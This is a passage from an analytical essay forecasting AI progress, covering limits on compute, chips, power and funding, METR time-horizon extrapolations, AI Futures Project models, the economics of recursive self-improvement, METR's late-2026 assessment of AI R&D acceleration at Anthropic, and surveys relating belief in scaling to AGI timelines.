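$$D = 20\sqrt{\frac{C}{120}} \approx 5.8 \times 10^{17} \text{ tokens}$$

The sceptic estimated that this was about 100,000 times as much text as seemed to exist, and warned that people hear "five orders of magnitude" and imagine that a few doublings will cover it.

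Reinforcement learning has largely removed this limit in mathematics and programming. A company can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on those. This isn't circular, because something other than the model checks the answers. The method helps much less where checking is slow. To learn which drug programmes or company mergers succeed, a model may need results that take years to come in, and 80,000 Hours lists this among the ways AI could progress more slowly than it expects.

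However, reinforcement learning now takes more than half of training compute, so the compute spent on it can no longer grow much faster than the total.

A lack of money should not stop scaling before 2028. Dario Amodei has projected that training a model of the size expected then will cost about $10 billion, and frontier AI already brings in more than $100 billion a year. Another hundredfold increase would take trillions of dollars, an investment on the scale of the railways in the industrial revolution. Companies could raise that much only if revenue kept climbing. Revenue grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 5.5-fold in the first nine months of 2026. If it keeps growing a little over threefold a year, it will reach $10 trillion around 2030, nearly a tenth of world output today.

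Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and delays to data centres. According to 24/7 Wall St., an index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic nevertheless had what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster flotation. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for the data centres of 2029 and 2030, but the effect on 2027 may be small because companies have already ordered chips.

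The growth of compute therefore depends partly on AI becoming more useful. If models stay poor at messy work, companies will eventually run out of easily checked tasks that customers will pay to have automated. 80,000 Hours expects that revenue would then stop growing, open models would catch up and investment would slow. So if the first premise failed, the second would tend to fail too.

Chips are a harder limit, because for some years no amount of money can produce many more of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. The number of these chips has grown much faster than TSMC's total output because they took over capacity that used to go to mobile phones, but they now use about half of its most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. Even at maximum production, ASML might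 support an increase of only 20% a year in chip output from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power would grow by a factor of about 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3), whereas it now roughly triples each year.

Computing power that triples every year grows ninefold in two years. At the slower rate, the same growth takes about five years. The slowdown is smaller if algorithms keep getting three times as efficient every year, because effective compute then takes about three years to grow as much as it used to in two. 80,000 Hours gives the same range, three to five years for what used to take two.

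Electricity is a softer limit. AI chips are on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase by 2030 would take that to 40%. Utilities would have to build many power stations, and regulators or a shortage of skilled workers might delay them. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so AI companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

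Better algorithms need researchers, and each discovery makes the next one harder to find. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025. This growth can probably continue to the end of the decade, but if the workforce has to double every one to three years, companies will run out of talented people to hire. Slower growth in chips would also slow work on algorithms, since researchers need computing power for their experiments. If growth in both the workforce and chips slows dramatically, progress that would have taken two years might take five to seven.

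The AI Futures Project expects much the same. Lifland and Kokotajlo assumed in February that growth in training compute and research staff would slow, and that progress would slow as a result, not counting any help from AI. A sudden shock could also slow progress. In February 2025 Metaculus put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25%, and a war there would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. Governments might slow development on purpose.

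So the case for fast growth is good until about 2028 and gets steadily weaker after that. A forecast of expert-level AI in 2028 depends little on this premise, but a forecast of 2033 based on present trends requires either chip makers to do much better than these estimates or AI to take over much of the research.

### Whether expert-level AI is within range

The next few years may bring another increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but the scaling laws can't tell us whether that would be enough for superintelligence. Past guesses at thresholds have been far off. The largest training run of 2028 might use about $2 \times 10^{28}$ operations. With better algorithms, that would be equivalent to about $6 \times 10^{30}$ operations using GPT-4's methods. Patel's sceptic estimated that a model would need more than 15,000 times as much to write a scientific paper. Yet models trained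 with less computation than the 2028 run have already proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

If growth stays at twelvefold a year, a 15,000-fold error shifts the date by only about four years.

Some objectors think models lack an ability that no amount of compute will supply. Patel's sceptic compares scaling to adding fuel to an aeroplane in the hope of reaching the moon. Objectors usually name continual learning as the missing ability. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it does not learn from a month on the job as a new employee would. Models also need far more examples than people do. If a fix requires only another driver of progress of the kind researchers find every year or two, it should arrive in time. If it requires something as fundamental as the transformer, the wait could be much longer. Advances of that kind occur about once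 a decade, according to 80,000 Hours. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in the next four years is $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or about a third, and it might not supply the missing ability.

One reply is that longer context windows, which let a model process more of a project at once, might make up for most of the missing ability without any breakthrough. Another is that people have been wrong about such gaps before. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object moves when someone pushes the table under it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could fairly consistently answer what would happen to the object. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a particular gap is permanent, but a much weaker reason to think that every remaining gap will close by 2030.

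The definitions of TED-AI and superintelligence don't include physical skill, so clumsy robots don't directly refute the argument, though they could delay the date. If inventions come mainly from trial and error in workshops, hospitals and factories, a machine that can only think will learn slowly about anything outside a computer. Discussing the AI Futures Project's November forecast in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says that people who expect later dates often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think the need to collect data in other fields will delay the step from there to TED-AI. METR's report on Anthropic has no evidence about that step. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck on "fuzzy" tasks plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

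The usual scales may also have no point that marks the goal. An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's tasks require little knowledge of the project and no dealings with other people. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A model might succeed at self-contained tasks of any length and still be unable to replace a programmer who spends the day finding out what other people want.

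The scale could also fail in the opposite way. An AI that stayed above the required success rate on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, even though its abilities were finite. To get there, the horizon would have to grow faster and faster. Some forecasters expect this acceleration once models can manage month-long tasks, because they think a year-long task requires mostly the same skills.

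### How the AI Futures model sets its threshold

The AI Futures Project's model tracks effective compute over time. To predict when an automated coder will arrive, it also needs an estimate of how much effective compute one would take, which nobody can measure. A well-known method from 2020 used the computing power of the human brain as a guide. The AI Futures model bases its estimate on trends in what AI can already do, and has used three such trends since August 2026.

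The original method starts from METR's time horizon. Each forecaster chooses the horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model estimates the effective compute at which AI should reach it. Lifland and colleagues admit to "huge weaknesses" in this method. They don't know which horizon to require, and they can't be sure that any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how much the horizon's growth will speed up as effective compute rises, which leads to vastly different dates.

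The group prefers coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, because the level needed is less uncertain. The full model treats coding as a set of tasks of varying difficulty, and AI takes over more of them as it improves. The forecaster enters today's uplift and how fast it is growing, which together determine how the difficulties are spread. The model then calculates the level at which AI can do every task. In the median case, uplift is 32 at that point. Kokotajlo used 20 in his simpler formula because he expects AIs to do some of the coding less efficiently than people would.

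The growth rate is hard to measure. In surveys, Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one had therefore grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, released during that period, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They assume that staff probably exaggerate, but a constant exaggeration would not affect the doubling time much. If the true gains were always a third of the reported ones, they would still have grown twelvefold. But if the exaggeration grew along with enthusiasm for the new models, the doubling time would look too short.

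Tadepalli suspects that the form of the question inflates the answers, since people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive might never say it makes them 1,100% more productive.

Revenue is the third measure. So far, the leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extends that relation and guesses how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. This method ties revenue to ability rather than directly to the calendar, so a slowdown in data centre construction would rightly delay the forecast date. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The group leaves both out of the formula and tries to allow for them by judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group's median estimate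 of the current growth rate was only five- to sevenfold.

Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the results. The methods' agreement in August is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three convert their answers into a level of effective compute and then use the same projection of its growth. If chip supply grows more slowly than projected, all three will give dates that are too early.

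In November the group turned from coding to research. It extended the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line to the level of a superhuman AI researcher, which gave July or September 2027. According to Lifland and colleagues, extending the trend in staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Neither calculation uses a time horizon, but both still require someone to judge what level of ability is sufficient.

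### From a three-hour task to a work-year

A single extrapolation shows which of these guesses matter most. If the horizon is now $H_0$, the goal is $H^*$ and the doubling time is $d$, the wait is

$$t = d \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

This calculation starts from an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in April 2026 and uses Kokotajlo's requirement, a work-year of 2,000 hours, as the goal. To reach it, the horizon has to grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. The table shows when that would happen if the horizon doubles every four months, as it has since 2024, or every seven months, as in the longer record. It also includes a goal ten times higher.

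| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | Mid-2030 | Late summer 2033 |

Raising the goal tenfold adds 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven adds 28 months even for the lower goal. At four months per doubling, the goal would have to be 128 times higher to cause the same delay, which means the AI would have to complete a task that would take a person 128 years. This is because the wait grows in proportion to the doubling time but only with the logarithm of the goal. The growth rate therefore matters more to the forecast than whether an automated coder needs a one-year or a three-year horizon.

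Errors in the starting point matter little for the same reason. 80,000 Hours still gives about three hours as the 80% horizon for September 2026, and starting from September would make every date in the table five months later. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons rise by 28–47% if the analysis includes people's failed attempts as well as their successes, which would make the dates one to four months earlier. A more worrying possibility is that METR's stronger testers tended to attempt the harder tasks, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

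There are other reasons to doubt that the doubling time will stay constant. Part of the fast growth since 2024 took models from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of half an hour, a range that Fithian found unusually easy, so a doubling time of four months may be too short for what comes next. The goal of a work-year is also far beyond anything METR has measured well. Of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and a work-year is 250 times as long as eight hours.

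Slower growth in chips, money or researchers would delay the date and make it much harder to predict. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until December 2028 and every 12 months from then on. That is about the slowdown 80,000 Hours expects if growth in both computing power and the research workforce drops sharply. By December 2028 the horizon has doubled eight times, to about 800 hours. The remaining 1.3 doublings to a work-year take 16 months, so AI reaches that goal in April 2030 instead of mid-2029. If the goal is ten work-years, AI doesn't reach it until August 2033. A tenfold disagreement about the goal therefore moves the date by 40 months, compared with 13 on the steady trend.

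This is why forecasts based on scaling tend to have an early peak and a long tail. If the threshold is low enough, AI reaches it while the inputs are still growing fast, so the possible dates lie close together. If the threshold is a little too high, each further doubling takes longer and the dates spread over many years. Assuming no major pause, 80,000 Hours gives roughly a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects arrives within the next few years, a 30% chance that it arrives later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. Todd adds that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

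## Whether AI research done by AI shortens the wait

If companies only kept adding chips and researchers at their present rate, they might build expert-level AI around 2030 and still be far from superintelligence. Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon afterwards think that once AI is good at AI research, it will speed up the work of improving AI, and the improved AI will speed up that work further. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Economists who have modelled the process think the acceleration could also die out, and until November 2026 there was little public evidence either way.

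### When the loop feeds itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat AI research like research in farming or semiconductors, where each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. Better AI adds research effort, but better algorithms also use up the easy ideas. Progress keeps speeding up by itself only if effort grows faster than the difficulty does. The economists call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would continue even if the company hired nobody and bought no more chips. Their condition, in simplified notation, is

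$$r \times u \times c > 1$$

Here $c$ is how much AI's ability rises when algorithms become more efficient, and $u$ is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more able. The return to research, $r$, is the percentage by which algorithms can improve for each 1% of extra effort without progress slowing down.

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on all three. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Judging from past models, making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points, so $c$ is 6.5. They set $r$ at 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. The condition then holds only if $u$ is more than 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

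The record up to the spring of 2026 falls short of that. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' speed. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up. Since $4^{1/16}$ is about 1.09, each point added about 9% to their speed. The product in the formula is then about 0.56, so each improvement in algorithms brought a little over half of the extra effort needed to keep up the pace. The economists think the fourfold figure is too high, in which case the loop was even weaker.

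This result is easy to overturn. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With research effort still tripling, that raises $r$ to 2.1 and lowers the required gain to about 7% per point, which the gains reported by the staff would meet. On the other hand, research effort may be growing much faster than before, which would lower $r$. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. And $u$ is probably rising, since the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

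Two of the economists, who work at METR, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note (METR, 2026). They thought the most uncertain link was the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Progress therefore need not start accelerating itself at the point where AI does all the research, as Good thought it would. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Progress could also start accelerating itself while people still did some of the work.

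The loop might also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost by slightly less than half, and improving it further saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

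AI could get much better at research on algorithms without improving as much at other work. The economists think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It might produce a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) years before AI that beats top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI).

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first detailed outside measurement of how much AI is speeding up AI research at a leading company. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic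 did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The team saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI (AECI). Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

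That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the answer also depends on how one assumes the difficulty of test tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

Unreleased models made a real difference to the estimate. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could count models the company never sold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged. The newer internal models make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

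METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October AI accounted for most of the increase, "perhaps" 80%. The 80% figure is a judgement, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

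Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

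There are some reasons to trust that judgement. METR controlled its own conclusions and disclosed awkward facts, including that Anthropic had offered a job to a team member, who declined it. It also admitted that it might lose access in future for criticising the redactions. The company's private view was close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic wrote there that the true figure might be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

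### What a doubling says about the researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued the next day that doubling the overall pace requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her calculation starts from effective compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth. In symbols, if $g_T$ and $g_M$ are the former exponential growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and overall progress is now $s$ times as fast, then algorithmic progress must have sped up by

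$$k = s + (s-1)\,\frac{g_T}{g_M}$$

For a doubling, $s$ is 2. If algorithms used to contribute as much as computing power, $k$ is 3, and if they contributed twice as much, $k$ is 2.5. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step goes from algorithms to the people who improve them. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster does not speed up discovery by as much. Cotra assumes a simple and common formula in which researcher labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$ matter equally:

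$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto L^{1/2}\,E^{1/2}$$

If $E$ stays on its old path, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. So AI must have made researchers between four and nine times as fast.

Even that would have been enough only at the start. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary speed-up would be perhaps tenfold, meaning that researchers would have to read, talk and think ten times as fast. Hiring could hardly achieve that, because ten people don't get ten times as much done in an hour as one person.

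The equal weights matter a great deal. If labour has weight $w$, the required speed-up is $k^{1/w}$, before any allowance for ideas getting harder:

| Weight of labour | Algorithms improve twice as fast | Algorithms improve three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| One-half (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| One-third | 8 | 27 |

The lowest weight has some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and a company that spends well should spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes. But a 27-fold speed-up is hard to believe. AI may also help researchers choose better experiments, so that they learn more from the same chips, or the overall acceleration may be smaller than METR thinks.

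Cotra points out that extrapolating naively from a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year. METR's published scores don't show that the acceleration is compounding. They support a shift from one steady rate to another about twice as fast, though a year of noisy scores is barely enough to distinguish that from a rate that is still rising. The main argument for compounding is that AI that has doubled the pace of progress should soon lead to better AI, which should raise the pace again. Whether it does depends on the condition $r \times u \times c > 1$, which the economists thought was not yet met.

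### The dates that follow

Within five days, the AI Futures Project had used METR's estimate to forecast dates. The group estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past, about what you get if you credit AI with 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$). By its account, this meant actual progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It then estimated in several ways when an SAR would arrive.

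| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point, extended | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation, extended | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a self-feeding loop | Some time in 2027 |
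| Speed-up reported by staff, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

To get the earliest date, the group used the same model as in August. The model simulates many futures with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the group discarded every future that did not match METR's estimate. Half of the remaining futures had an SAR by February 2027. In a typical one, AI's research taste had reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. When the group also required that AI's contribution had been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates moved later because this ruled out some of the fastest futures.

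The group acknowledges that its August model gave such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings. So the February date comes from a small set of unusual runs of a model that probably has something wrong with it. Discarding the other runs makes the model agree with the new evidence but doesn't correct the fault. I put less weight on the February date than on the simpler estimates.

 

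Most of the simpler estimates have the opposite weakness. They extend a recent trend and ignore any further speed-up from automation, so their dates will be too late if the loop is getting stronger. The method based on ECI points tracks $u$, which Cunningham and colleagues considered the hardest of their three quantities to measure. Lifland and colleagues infer that each point has recently added more to research speed than the point before. Extending that rise gives December 2027 if staff reports of their speed-up are accurate, or July if AI was contributing almost nothing a year ago, since the rise would then have been steeper.

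Only Davidson's model covers superintelligence itself in much detail. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the loop on a limited supply of chips. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd separately extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This matches the group's late-2027 date, but the agreement adds little evidence because both calculations use the same company's data.

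### Whether chips would hold it back

If an experiment needs a thousand chips for a week, ten times as many researchers can't run ten times as many experiments without more chips. How much this matters depends on whether researchers' work can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of an economic model and got conflicting answers.

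Better algorithms may also need larger training runs before their benefits appear. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the initial training on text have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. An AI researcher limited to today's chips might find fewer useful improvements than the past record suggests. But companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because they knew more chips were coming. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well at smaller scales.

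The best reply to the chip objection is that Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace without faster growth in training compute. But that measure leaves out the computing power used for experiments, which can be far larger. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to work other than final training runs. If Anthropic's researchers also got more chips for experiments than the old trend would have given them, Cotra's tenfold figure is too high.

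Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A shortage of chips could still become a bottleneck later, especially if researchers keep getting faster while chip production slows at the end of the decade.

### One company and its benchmarks

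When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's scores the better guide. A relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the acceleration. Part of the increase may be a delayed effect of reasoning models, because the comparison period began in March 2024, before they brought the faster progress that Epoch AI measured.

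Using 1.4 instead of 2 for $s$ makes a large difference. With $s = 1.4$, Cotra's formula has algorithms improving 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which requires only about three times the labour. That increase in labour would still be striking, but it is much less than ten times.

Benchmarks consist mostly of problems with clear answers, and companies can train for them. METR says that the link to broader ability in the real world is uncertain. This uncertainty matters less for forecasting an SAR than for forecasting TED-AI, because much of AI research also consists of well-specified work, such as making training cheaper without losing accuracy. Higher benchmark scores are weak evidence that AI will soon run a company or treat a patient better than the best people can. Models are also nearing the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks, which could hide progress as easily as training for the tests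 could exaggerate it.

### How much to believe the staff

In October Anthropic's staff said in informal emoji polls on Slack that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's figure of ten. METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

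A tenfold speed-up is also hard to achieve. If a fifth of a researcher's work still takes as long as before, the overall speed-up can't exceed fivefold, however fast the rest becomes. In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up of this kind very unlikely.

Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's own sense of their productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each contributing eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the eightfold increase still implies more than a doubling of researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is worth as much as it was before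 2025, so the gain is smaller if coding agents make code longer or sloppier.

METR's central estimate comes from the models' scores and from evidence that Anthropic withheld, so it does not depend on these reports. Some of the AI Futures Project's dates do depend on them, most directly the mid-2028 date.

### Slowing down on purpose

All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress from the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its filing to go public, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

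Governments and local opposition could also slow the work. Cunningham and colleagues note that local resistance helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. These cancellations would matter more for later years than for an SAR in 2027.

A compulsory wait between models would take effect sooner. If a company builds a new model every three months, a 14-day wait like the one Anthropic has announced lengthens each cycle by about 15%. If AI research cuts the cycle to one month, the same wait lengthens it by nearly half. A fixed delay therefore slows a company proportionally more as AI speeds up its research, provided the company and its rivals keep to it.

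## Whether believers in scaling do predict earlier dates, and why

Commentators often describe one camp that thinks scaling up present methods will be enough and expects superintelligence soon, and another that doubts both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the first camp "scaling maximalists" and describes them as expecting AGI as early as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Its "paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning is sound but needs something more, and their dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. These are ideal types, and the review includes the dates in its description of each, so the scheme can't show that real people who believe in scaling also expect earlier dates.

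To show that believers in scaling predict earlier dates, someone would have to ask the same people whether scaling will suffice and when they expect AGI, then publish how closely the answers match. No survey seems to have done this. The closest surveys suggest a link, but probably a modest one among researchers as a whole.

The LEAP panel could settle the matter. Its founders complained in their first report of "little work systematically mapping the full spectrum of views", as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes them, and wanted to know why people hold the views they do. In spring 2026 they asked panellists when AGI would arrive and which factors would enable or block it by 2040. These are nearly the right questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, gives the dates in its summary without relating them to the factors.

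### Surveys that asked the same people

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports survey answers from 327 researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. All had at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences, and they made up about 5% of those eligible. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the resources that could exist this century, would solve any important practical problem in the field, but 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. So roughly 40% or more thought that large models had brought AGI closer without thinking that scaling would be enough to solve the field's problems.

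The team also calculated how strongly each pair of answers was correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who thought a model trained only on text could understand language were more likely to see progress towards AGI (0.42) and to think scaling would suffice (0.30). The scaling and AGI statements are not among the 20 most strongly correlated pairs from different parts of the survey, the weakest of which has a correlation of 0.28. Their correlation is therefore no higher than about 0.28, so either answer would account for at most 8% of the variation in the other.

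When the team searched for clusters of opinion, enthusiasm for scale and the belief that AGI was getting closer fell mainly into separate clusters. The larger cluster explained only 12% of the variation in the answers, and Michael and colleagues warn that "individuals cannot be cleanly split into these camps". These results don't involve dates, and the survey closed in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Researchers' opinions on scaling and AGI may have become more closely linked since then, as they watched language models prove theorems.

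A later survey did ask for dates. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, had 421 people forecast how AI would perform by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, those who expected HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. This links individuals' dates to their other forecasts, but those forecasts were of test scores about a year ahead. Such scores have more to do with whether abilities will keep rising than with whether present methods can reach HLMI.

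The AI Digest's forecasters were also an unusual group. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Because the group included so few outright sceptics, the survey could easily understate how strongly the two beliefs are correlated in the wider population.

### Comparisons between groups

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These two statements roughly measure belief in scaling and how far off the experts expect AGI to be. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Overall, 27% agreed with the first statement and 42% with the second. The table gives the average rating by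 profession, from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

| Group | Existing paradigms can produce AGI | AGI is too far away to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | 3.57 | 1.86 |
| Academics | 2.40 | 3.18 |
| Industry | 2.29 | 2.93 |

Safety researchers fit the expected pattern, as they had much more faith in present methods than the other two groups and were much less inclined to call AGI remote. But the group's published averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests it had only seven members, and most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. People in industry went slightly against the pattern. They had a little less faith in present methods than academics but were also a little less inclined to call AGI remote, though differences that small are probably noise.

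The wording of the second statement is also a problem, because someone could expect AGI in 2060 and still think it worth worrying about. Safety researchers are presumably the most likely to feel that way, so their low score on that statement may reflect their priorities as much as the dates they expect.

A larger survey found similar doubts about scaling. For a report published in March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) questioned 475 people, of whom two-thirds worked mainly in academia and about a fifth in corporate research. Of these, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Such doubts may well explain why published researchers give later dates than company leaders, as people who cite the survey often imply, but the two groups also differ in many other ways, including age, income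 and the kind of work they do.

The answers also depend on how respondents read "scaling up current AI approaches". Taken literally, it means using the same methods with more computing power. Many people who predict early dates expect several new methods along the way, as Todd does, so they could have honestly answered "unlikely".

In LEAP, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both eight-hour software tasks and AGI. This also fits the pattern, but two groups are too few to establish a correlation.

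Belief in scaling may go with earlier dates when groups are compared, without doing so within each group. Suppose everyone at an AI company believes in scaling and expects AGI in 2030, and everyone at a university doubts scaling and expects AGI in 2050. Pooling them gives a perfect correlation, but it would be the same whether people's views on scaling led to their dates or where they work explained both.

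### How a belief about scaling becomes a date

The simplest explanation for a link is that people reason from one belief to the other. Patel did so openly in 2023, when he expected AGI by 2040 if scaling worked and a far longer wait if it didn't.

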